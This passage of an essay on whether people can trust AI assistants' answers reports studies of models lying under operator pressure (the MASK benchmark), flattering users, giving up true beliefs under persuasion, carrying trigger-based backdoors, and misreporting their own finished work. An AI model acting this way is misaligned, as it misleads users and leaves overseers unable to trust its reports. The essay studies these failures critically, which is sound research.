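She may also lose a reason to believe the answer, depending on how much accountability contributes to accuracy. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a paper about when AI systems may state things to the public without qualification, grants that an output may count as a person's assertion if that person authorises or adopts it, but adds that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't supply grounds for it. If a company promised to answer for every sentence its assistant produced, the promise wouldn't make any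 false sentence true.

The promise could matter indirectly, by giving the company a reason to prevent mistakes. In the earlier example, the woman was 90 per cent confident after reassurance from a source that wrongly called one in ten unsafe pairs safe. If only the fear of blame kept that rate so low, and it would otherwise be three in ten, then without that fear the source's reassurance would raise her confidence to only 75 per cent. If testing and better training brought the rate back down to one in ten, her confidence would return to 90 per cent, even though there would be nobody to blame for a mistake.

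Compensation can also make it sensible to act on an answer without making the answer more likely to be true. A traveller might reasonably act on a doubtful answer about a fare if the airline promised to make up the difference. The woman has less use for such a promise, because money won't undo a bad reaction to her tablets.

The assurance view is therefore most convincing about what people can demand of those who tell them things. It doesn't show that only an accountable speaker can justify a belief. But accountability often gives hearers a reason to believe when they have little other evidence, as the pharmacist's licence does for a new customer. A woman using an assistant for the first time has no such assurance. She has no one to complain to, and she also has no reason to believe the answer until she finds other evidence that the assistant is accurate about medicines.

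## Whether an AI's sincerity matters

A customer depends on a pharmacist both to know the answer and to give the answer she knows. A published score for an assistant's accuracy about medicines reflects both, but only under the conditions of the test. If the test puts no pressure on the assistant, the score won't show how it answers under pressure.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether the distinction between mistakes and lies applies to AI assistants. Some hold that an assistant has no beliefs and so can be neither sincere nor insincere, and that users need only ask how often it is wrong. Others hold that researchers can find out what a model represents as true and compare that with what it says.

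### Speech that is indifferent to truth

Magnus borrowed the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who contrasts it with lying. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to pay attention to the truth, because he wants to lead his hearer away from it. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt explains that bullshit need not be false, and that a bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts or about his beliefs. But he does misrepresent what he is up to. For example, a student who writes an essay on a book he hasn't read is hiding his ignorance of the book rather than the truth about it.

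In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is at least "soft" bullshit, meaning that it is produced with indifference to the truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they reasoned, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, those come from its design, and its designers wanted text that reads like a person's, which can be false. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They think ChatGPT may meet this condition too, because its function is to seem like a normal partner in conversation.

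They also object to calling its errors hallucinations. When someone hallucinates, her normal perception has gone wrong, whereas a language model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. This is the best part of their case. If nothing in the model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, it makes little sense to ask whether the model is saying what it believes.

But indifference to truth doesn't by itself make a source unreliable, as the online shop's website showed, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. Their description of a model as a bullshitter best fits one that has only learned to continue text. They connect a system's purpose with the process that selected it, much as biologists say hearts are for pumping blood. By that standard, as Butlin and Viebahn also suggest, training that rewards correct answers can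 give a model the purpose of answering correctly. If training rewards only a grader's approval, the bullshitter description still fits fairly well.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes a language model as walking across an enormous graph of text fragments, where each step leads to a likely next fragment. In this description, true and false continuations differ only in how likely they are, so the model never tests, holds or withdraws a claim. The paper compares this process with human judgment at seven stages and identifies a difference at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. Metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, matters most for sincerity. People can notice that they are unsure and keep quiet. On this account, a model that writes "I'm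 not sure" is only producing another likely continuation, so its doubts are no more sincere than its claims.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim. The user feels that she knows something without having judged it, and they think this would be true even if every answer were accurate. But a pharmacist's customer also leaves the judging to someone else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the pharmacist has at least judged the matter, while a language model judges nothing. That is a claim about what happens inside the model, and experiments can test part of it. If models can't track how reliable their own statements are, asking a model about its statements shouldn't help people pick out the false ones.

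### Comparing what a model says with what it takes to be true

Those on the other side don't have to show that models have beliefs as people do. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France should also direct a traveller in France to Paris if he asks the way to the capital. The model lies if it makes a statement that contradicts its belief in order to get someone to accept that statement as true. A model whose belief is false is mistaken but may still be honest.

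The benchmark consists of 1,500 examples that people wrote for it. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard run by one of the test's creators, describes the procedure. Testers ask the model a neutral question three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the three answers agree, the testers ask two related questions once each, and the model counts as having a belief only if all its answers are consistent. Separately, they give the model a prompt that makes a false answer useful. Another language model records what the model asserts in each reply, and a program compares the results. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict 86 per cent of the time.

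The pressure takes several forms. In 27 per cent of the 500 private examples, the operator's instructions give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something different. The testers skip the neutral questions in these cases because the model already has the fact. Other examples ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation. In one example that gentic.news describes, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had been told that Colorado's poverty rate was 9.8 per cent in 2020. When a user asked for a script to convince senators that poverty had risen, the model made up a figure of 12.5 per cent.

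In the first results, from March 2025 and now dated, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples and GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of ten leading models, at 26.6 per cent. Many other replies were evasive, and no model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). If lies were no different from mistakes, a model that knew more should have made fewer false statements, whether or not it was under pressure.

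Models have since come to differ widely in honesty, with scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard running from about 42 to 96, where 100 means no lies. When they reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) reports a rerun of the test on seven newer models. Most followed the old pattern of greater accuracy without greater honesty, but two of the most accurate were much more honest than the trend predicted. A user therefore can't assume that a more capable model is more sincere.

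A model can also score high while evading many questions. The leaderboard does not count a reply as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no stable belief, and roughly 25 to 35 per cent of replies fall into these two groups. If a model scores 95 and 30 of its 100 replies are of this kind, then 5 of the 70 replies that can be compared with a belief are lies, or about 7 per cent.

A defender of the bullshit view could accept all these figures. A system that merely suited its words to the occasion would also respond differently to a neutral question and to a request for a persuasive script. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model intends to deceive, because Ren and colleagues built that intention into the scenarios. Some of the replies also look more like obedience than lying. A user who asks for a misleading script isn't deceived when she gets one, though the senators may be. For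 the woman with the two medicines, the important cases are those in which the model misleads its own user.

### Asking a model about its own answers

According to gentic.news, when researchers removed the pressure on GPT-4o and had it review its answers, it said it had lied in 83.6 per cent of the cases that the benchmark had flagged. This suggests that GPT-4o was not only suiting its words to the occasion, since a model that did only that might be expected to rate its false statements as highly as its true ones.

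*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) examined this more closely in three openly available models. Each model rated every answer twice, first for how likely it was to be correct and then for how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. In a sincere person the two usually go together. The scenarios came from three collections, including 334 items from MASK. A separate model read each reply and the reasoning behind it, and flagged any reply that tried to mislead someone.

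The three models gave deceptive replies to between 8 and 27 per cent of the MASK items, even though they weren't instructed to say anything false. Two of them, Qwen and GLM, gave enough deceptive replies for a close comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated these replies 0.22 to 0.49 lower than their other replies for likely correctness, but only 0.02 to 0.18 lower for how firmly they could defend them. The gap between the two ratings widened when the researchers asked for falsehoods stated as confidently as possible. In one set of scenarios, Qwen's readiness to defend its false answers was 0.44 when it only had to make them seem honest and 0.85 when it had to be as confident as possible, while its rating of their likely correctness stayed below 0.1. Readers respond to the model's readiness to defend a reply when they should respond to its rating of likely correctness. Given two deceptive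 replies to the same prompt, they said in 78 per cent of comparisons that they would sooner follow the one the model was readier to defend.

To check whether the low ratings simply reflected the prompts that produced the answers, the researchers showed each question and answer to the same model in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The two models rated their uninstructed deceptive answers between 0.16 and 0.56 on average, and their other answers between 0.77 and 0.81. Given one deceptive and one non-deceptive answer chosen at random, picking the one with the lower original rating would identify the deceptive answer between 72 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the scenarios.

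This is strong evidence against the claim that models can't track the reliability of what they produce. It doesn't settle whether what they track counts as belief, and a sceptic can point out that the new conversation was just another neutral question. But users don't need to settle that, because either way the model had information that its first answer didn't reflect, and a different question brought it out.

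The method fails for a model that has learned the falsehood. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated the likelihood that their false answers were correct at 0.84 and 0.87. By the MASK benchmark's definitions, they were mistaken rather than lying, and asking them how sure they were gave no warning. The distinction is useful in practice because asking again in a neutral setting can expose an answer that the model gave under pressure, but not one that it gets wrong in every setting.

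*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models' dishonest answers are less stable than their honest ones. The researchers gave models dilemmas and varied the cost of honesty. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and honesty costs from 1,000 to 100,000 dollars. Models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time when they had to answer at once. They favoured it more often when they reasoned first, and generally more so the longer they reasoned, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to think. Rewording the dilemma, running the model again or adding random noise to its internal activity turned deceptive recommendations into honest ones much more often than the reverse.

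The study measured which course of action models recommend, not how honest they are with the user. A model could advise everyone to tell the truth and still invent a reference. The study does show that these models don't recommend honesty and deception equally readily, though one might expect them to if honesty played no part in how they work. It also gives users a reason not to rely on a model's visible reasoning to predict what it will recommend. Another model read that reasoning with any announcement of the decision cut off. It identified 97 per cent of the cases that ended in an honest recommendation, but did no better than about chance on those that ended in a deceptive one.

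### Whether the beliefs last

A speaker can hardly be sincere if her beliefs don't last through the conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models hold on to facts that much else depends on. They began each conversation with a false statement: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat, or that 2 + 2 = 5. After the model had rejected the statement, the user tried twenty ways of changing its answer, one per turn. The user sometimes appealed to friendship and trust, and sometimes argued that a model trained on text has no real knowledge and so can't be sure of anything, but never gave evidence about the fact in question.

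All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. In one exchange, a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner whether it was willing to be vulnerable and accept that the Earth was flat, and it agreed. Some of the eight successors from February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on the earlier models, but the researchers still found a way to make each one give in. The newer models conceded that their confidence came only from patterns in their training text, then treated this as a reason to give up the fact. Sokol and colleagues expect that a person would more often admit that she couldn't answer the argument and go on believing that the Earth was round, but they didn't test any people.

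The scoring may make the models look less steady than they are. Suspending judgment counted as giving way. So did a single lapse in any of five runs of twenty turns, so a model could stand firm in 99 replies out of 100 and still count as having given in. Few people who ask an AI about their tablets have first put it through twenty rounds of manipulation. Why the models gave way matters more for sincerity. They withdrew claims because the user wanted them to or had won an argument about something else, without having learned anything new about Spain or the Moon.

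### When the answer depends on what the user thinks

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier research that found it widespread in models trained on human feedback, probably because the people who graded the answers preferred agreeable ones.

An assistant's tendency to agree with its user has no close equivalent in an honest human expert. A kind pharmacist may soften bad news, but her view of whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on what the customer hopes to hear. Human flatterers usually want something and don't believe what they say, and a listener who notices what they want can discount their words. An assistant that agrees with the woman about her tablets gives her no such warning. It may also be unclear whether the model has hidden its own view or adopted hers. Either way, its answer partly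 copies her opinion, and she may mistake it for an independent one.

Bayes' theorem shows how much this weakens the assistant's reassurance as evidence. Suppose she thinks her medicines are as likely to be safe together as not, and she asks, "These are fine together, aren't they?" Suppose also that the assistant agrees with such suggestions 95 per cent of the time when they are true and 60 per cent of the time when they are false. In a thousand such cases, it agrees with 475 of the 500 true suggestions and 300 of the 500 false ones. Its agreement therefore raises the probability that the medicines are safe only to 475 in 775, or about 61 per cent. With the error rates used earlier, the same reassurance in reply to a neutral question raises it to 90 per cent.

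Disagreement is almost as informative as before. If the assistant rejects every suggestion it doesn't agree with, it rejects 25 true ones and 200 false ones, so a rejected suggestion has an 11 per cent chance of being right, compared with 10 per cent for the neutral question. If she has shown which answer she wants, she should give a welcome answer much less weight, but take an unwelcome one about as seriously as ever.

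Recent models seem to do better than this example. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also tests whether a model corrects users who start from something false. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview passed this test 80 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76 per cent of the time. If every failure counted as agreement with a false suggestion, and the chance of agreeing with a true one were still 95 per cent, agreement from Mythos Preview would raise the woman's confidence to about 83 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the example. She would still do better to ask without showing what she hopes to hear.

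### What developers ask for, and what they get

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for more honesty than most people expect of each other, and rules out even white lies. Claude should also express neither more nor less confidence than it has. These rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a one-sided essay at a user's request. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users through false statements or selective framing. Under a separate rule against sycophancy, the facts in an answer shouldn't change with the way the user phrases the question. A model that always followed this rule would give the woman the same information about her tablets whatever she hoped to hear.

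Publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, and GPT-4.5, released the following February, lied in 43.5 per cent of the examples in the MASK test. *The MASK Benchmark*, a forum post by the test's makers, reports that telling models at the start of a conversation to be honest improved honesty by about 12 per cent, though they still lied in many cases.

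Anthropic trains its models towards the values in its constitution and runs the MASK test on them itself. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 95.4 per cent for honesty. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than Opus 4.5, scored 92 per cent, apparently on the same test, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). These scores are high, even allowing for evasive replies and for Anthropic testing its own models, but they don't rise steadily from one model to the next.

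In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when an operator's instructions asked it to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A harmless falsehood told to suit somebody is close to a white lie, so this behavior also fails to meet the constitution's standard. A commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes the honesty results as mixed and a net regression.

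Models have improved more clearly in reporting on their own work, about which the user often has no other source of information. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its programming work 4.6 per cent of the time, against 65.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A model can therefore become more honest about what it has done while becoming more likely to repeat an operator's falsehood, and users could not learn both from a single honesty score.

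The woman at home can't see an operator's instructions. Probably no one has told a general assistant to mislead her about her tablets, so if it answers a neutral question wrongly, ignorance is the more likely cause. But if she asks the chatbot of a shop that sells a herbal remedy for high blood pressure, the shop may have told it what to say about taking the remedy with her tablets. She can't judge from the underlying model's score on neutral questions about medicines how often it would follow misleading instructions.

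## Whether signs of competence learned from people hold for AI

Even if nobody has told an assistant to mislead her, the woman with the two medicines has to judge how competent it is. If a pharmacist correctly explains how two rarely prescribed drugs interact, a customer can safely assume that he also knows about aspirin. If he talks like a pharmacist, he has probably studied pharmacy. People constantly make both inferences about each other, and they are usually right. Whether the inferences also work for an AI assistant depends on whether one that answers hard questions correctly can also answer easier ones, as a person usually can, and on whether its writing changes when its answers become unreliable.

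### From hard tasks to easy ones

People learn most subjects in roughly the same order, so someone who can do calculus can nearly always add fractions. Examiners rely on this. Many standardised tests use a statistical method called item response theory, which gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty. Under this method, the more a pupil's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, the more likely the pupil is to answer correctly.

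Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is as likely to be strong as weak. Strong pupils answer 98 per cent of easy questions and 80 per cent of hard ones correctly, while weak pupils answer 80 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones correctly. If the new pupil gets a hard question right, the chance that she is strong rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but getting an easy one right raises it only to 55. Getting a hard question wrong lowers the chance from 50 to 20 per cent, and getting an easy one wrong lowers it to 9. The teacher therefore learns more from a right answer if the question is hard, and more from a wrong answer if it is easy.

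Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right, while the average person got 67 per cent. But ChatGPT did no better on the questions people found easy than on those they found hard, failing about a fifth at every level of difficulty.

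More than 900 other participants predicted how ChatGPT would do. They gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest questions and 65 per cent on the hardest. It failed a fifth of the questions whatever their difficulty, so they expected too much of it on the easy ones and too little on the hard ones. Like the teacher, they lost more confidence when they saw it fail an easy question than a hard one, and gained more when they saw it solve a hard question than an easy one. But because its failure rate didn't depend on difficulty, failing an easy question was no stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit of expecting an AI system to succeed and fail where a person would "human projection".

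ChatGPT's flat record comes from one old model and one kind of question. In *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported a less extreme pattern across several families of models. The models made more mistakes on tasks that people find harder, but users couldn't count on a right answer for even the easiest tasks. Someone who judged the models by what people find difficult would therefore have trusted them too much on easy tasks.

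People also expect an AI that does well or badly in one subject to do the same in others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every twelve questions, each participant estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had matched the other person and the AI for accuracy. Participants who never saw the real scores expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Participants who did see the scores still expected the AI's results in different topics to be much more closely related than a person's, although the real patterns were similar.

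People also project onto AI when questions have no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked 300 people to make choices about risk, saving, sharing and strategy, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. With 100 tokens to share with a stranger, people gave away 27 on average and GPT-4o gave away 49. Their average prediction for GPT-4o was 32. In all nine problems that people had faced themselves, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so people who gave more expected GPT-4o to give more.

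This experiment didn't measure competence, and GPT-4o had to answer without first working through the problem. But many questions about medicines involve this kind of choice. Whether a small chance of a bad reaction is worth taking depends partly on how much someone dislikes risk, and the woman may assume the assistant weighs the risk as she would.

### What one answer leads people to expect of the next

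Most users decide what to ask an assistant after seeing how it handles a few questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people use the answers they have seen to predict other answers, which it calls the human generalisation function. To measure this, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

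For most pairs of questions picked at random, people's expectations didn't change. This is consistent with the trivia study, because a single answer is much weaker evidence than a score on twelve questions. The changes that did occur were consistent enough that a small language model trained on people's judgements could predict fairly well when they would happen. It predicted that a wrong answer changes people's expectations more often than a right one. For example, people are more likely to change their expectations of an AI's chemistry knowledge after it gets a simple question about colours wrong than after it gets the same question right.

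These inferences sometimes failed badly. Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, correctly identified Hume's view of the basis of morality. It then failed a question about who had done something clearly wrong, a person who stuck a knife in a man's heart or a father who took away his son's games as a punishment. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but lost track in another that was almost identical. In both cases, people who saw it answer the first question correctly became more confident that it would get the second one right.

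Because of failures like these, a better model can be worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model would do better on any ordinary test because it can do everything the first can and more.

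Suppose a student has 300 questions, 100 of each kind. She notices that the arithmetic-only model can't do calculus, so she gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. She sees the other model solve a multivariable problem and concludes that it can do all the mathematics that comes before, so she gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so the better model has the higher error rate on the questions she gives it.

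She also gets twice as many right answers from the better model, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does her. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful, since 200 minus 100 is 100. If it does more harm, she is better off with the model that only does arithmetic. If she had known about the gap in the better model, she would have had 200 right answers and no wrong ones.

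Vafa and colleagues looked for the same reversal in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations fitted each model's performance. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then weighted mistakes so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if she is at least 99 per cent sure its answer is right. With this weighting GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca came first, at 0.392. The reversal is small, and the researchers used their trained model to estimate what people would expect instead of asking them. The evidence from these scores that such reversals are common is therefore weaker than the evidence from the imaginary student's arithmetic that they are possible.

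### When the AI looks less human

People may project partly because assistants have names, chat, and appear to type. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78 per cent of the easier set and 23 per cent of the harder set, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both, so it was best to use a person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Participants assigned 60 problems to a person or the AI, one at a time, and saw whether each choice worked. They then decided who should solve 20 more. Half of the participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and seemed to type its answers, and the other half used a "black box".

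In the Morgan group, 34 per cent chose the AI for everything and 55 per cent made the best choice, compared with 15 and 73 per cent in the black-box group. Only 117 people took part, however. In an earlier, larger sample, the black box also reduced over-use but didn't lead more people to the best choice, apparently because many of them misjudged which problems people find hard. Using the AI for all 20 problems also lowered the expected score only slightly, to about 13 right answers from about 14 with the best policy.

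Human projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, answers questions by choosing from a stock of replies that people have checked, so it goes wrong when it chooses the wrong reply. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three of its good answers followed by two useless ones. Some participants saw mistakes that a person might make. For example, when asked which brand of baby car seat to buy, Dewey explained where in the car to put the seat. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as answering that question with a reply about baby food brands. Other parents had rated the two kinds of reply as equally useless.

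Trust fell 75 per cent further after the strange mistakes. When people were offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles, 39 per cent of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Fewer of them used the chatbot in the next three weeks, but this comparison rests on about 6 people against 15.

A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem confused or inattentive, and doubting his other answers would be sensible. Dewey's mistake showed only that its matching program had paired the wrong texts, and most of its answers were very useful. Parents are also least likely to act on strange mistakes, because they can see that the advice doesn't answer their question. But the woman with the tablets might well follow a wrong answer that looks just like a right one.

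### Fluent and lengthy answers

Philosophers treated sensible conversation as a sign of thought long before chatbots existed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall Descartes's view that a machine might produce certain words in response to certain prompts, but could never arrange words to suit every situation. Language models now respond suitably in most situations. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in such text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They say this impression can be much stronger than the evidence for it, without claiming that it is always wrong.

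The woman at home needs to know only whether there is knowledge behind the answer she got, not whether there is a mind. Magnus argued that a chatbot's expert style is no sign of knowledge. Experiments can show how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones by their wording.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions and a model's answers, most with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants knew little about the subjects. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

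Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well if a randomly chosen right answer usually has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would favour the right answer 50 per cent of the time. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time, and the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations was higher for it about 60 per cent of the time. Readers also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

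The researchers then varied how long the explanations were. Readers trusted long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers behaved like the children who assumed that whoever told them more about dibleurs knew more. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to argue at length even for wrong answers, since the people who grade answers tend to prefer detailed ones. Also, once a model has stated an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

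Readers responded much more sensibly to expressions of doubt. They were most confident when an answer began "I am sure", less confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when it began "I am not sure". In the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Listening for doubt therefore helped them, but the models' ordinary wording gave them too little information. Even with the matched wording, they didn't answer more questions correctly themselves, because they had no knowledge of their own to use instead. The woman is better placed, since she can ring the pharmacist when an answer sounds doubtful.

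The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which got only 50 to 63 per cent of the questions right because the researchers had picked so many difficult ones. How much readers overestimated these models is now mostly of historical interest. But the effect of length depends more on how people read than on the model, so it may well persist with newer models.

### How uneven AI abilities are in 2026

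AI systems have since helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If a person had done this, people would assume that he could also count coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. But the questions came in groups of four close variants, and the chance that these models would answer all four correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in total, was between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent.

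If mistakes happened at random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figures are higher, so the mistakes cluster on particular questions. The model is very reliable on most simple questions and quite unreliable on a few, though they may all look equally simple to the person asking. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved recognising things in images, so the woman is probably safer typing the names of her medicines than photographing the boxes.

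The researchers kept only questions that earlier models had sometimes failed and that most people could answer, so the exam overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models, because people were right less often on a single try (91 per cent of the time) and the researchers didn't ask anyone to answer the same question more than once. Even so, the results show that models' failures are still hard to foresee from human experience.

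The difference from people was much larger on some visual tasks, such as counting regions or tangled loops. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported that the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent of these tasks, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5 per cent, although it was among the strongest models at reasoning and programming. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these scores may already be out of date, but they show that a model's strength in one field was a poor guide to its strength in another.

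Unevenness also appears in text. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) used 80 programming problems that the best models solved without failure in Python and JavaScript, two very common languages. In obscure languages, the best result was 11.2 per cent. Human programmers find such languages awkward too, but a drop of 89 points on the same problems suggests that the models' skill depended heavily on having seen a lot of similar text. A question about a rare drug may likewise be much less familiar to a model than one about a common drug, even if it is no harder for a pharmacist with the right reference book.

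*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review whose benchmark figures date mostly from 2025, describes models that pass tests of a concept but fail when they have to use it, as Llama 2 did with Hume and the knife. It also argues that human experts usually know the limits of their competence better than current models do. A practical consequence, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), is that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people, like the calculus student, can't work out where it is reliable.

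### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

An assistant could make up for uneven abilities by telling users when to doubt it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence is strongly related to how often they are right, especially for models that reason before answering. But their confidence didn't vary enough with task difficulty, and they tended to be overconfident in some areas, including logical reasoning.

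*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.81, while one given with 60 per cent confidence scores 0.36. Two models did better than the human tester. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. A user who picks an assistant for its accuracy therefore can't assume that its stated confidence is also the most reliable.

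Models did worse when the evidence they needed was hard to find. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six companies, reports that they gave 167 wrong answers in a test with buried evidence, 120 of them with more than 80 per cent confidence. The audit also found that models claiming 90 to 100 per cent confidence were right far less often than that, which is evidence of poor calibration. The number of confident wrong answers doesn't prove this by itself, because a well-calibrated model that gives a thousand answers at 90 per cent confidence will still get about a hundred wrong.

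A user can apply Bayes' theorem to work out how much to trust such confidence. In the audit, 72 per cent of wrong answers came with more than 80 per cent confidence, and 9 per cent came with less than 50 per cent confidence. Suppose that the corresponding shares for right answers are 95 per cent and 1 per cent, and that half of all answers are right. A confident answer then has a 57 per cent chance of being right, only a little above the initial 50 per cent, while a doubtful one has a 10 per cent chance. With figures like these, a user should take an assistant's doubts seriously and give its confidence little weight.

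The missing information is often inside the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a reasoning model that stated 90 per cent confidence in a wrong answer. Across four sets of factual questions, a simple measurement of the model's internal activity was much better calibrated than its stated confidence. So at least some newer models still have the gap that Steyvers and colleagues found in older ones, between the model's internal confidence and what users could gather from its text.

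Training can reduce the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, to state the confidence they had measured inside it, the average gap fell from about 18 percentage points to 2, and from 54 points to 11 on kinds of question it hadn't trained on. After similar training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that had been confident when wrong was mostly unsure when wrong, and its reasoning was no worse. But these models stated their confidence because researchers had asked or trained them to. An ordinary user usually gets prose with no number attached, and benefits only if the prose itself expresses the model's doubt.

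### Whether better models close the gap

There are good reasons to expect the signs of competence people learned from each other to work better as AI improves. Models learn from what people have written and from how people grade their answers, so tasks that are harder for people may also tend to be harder for models, as they were for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Developers could also try to make these signs more reliable. Vafa and colleagues propose that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest taking people's expectations into account in training.

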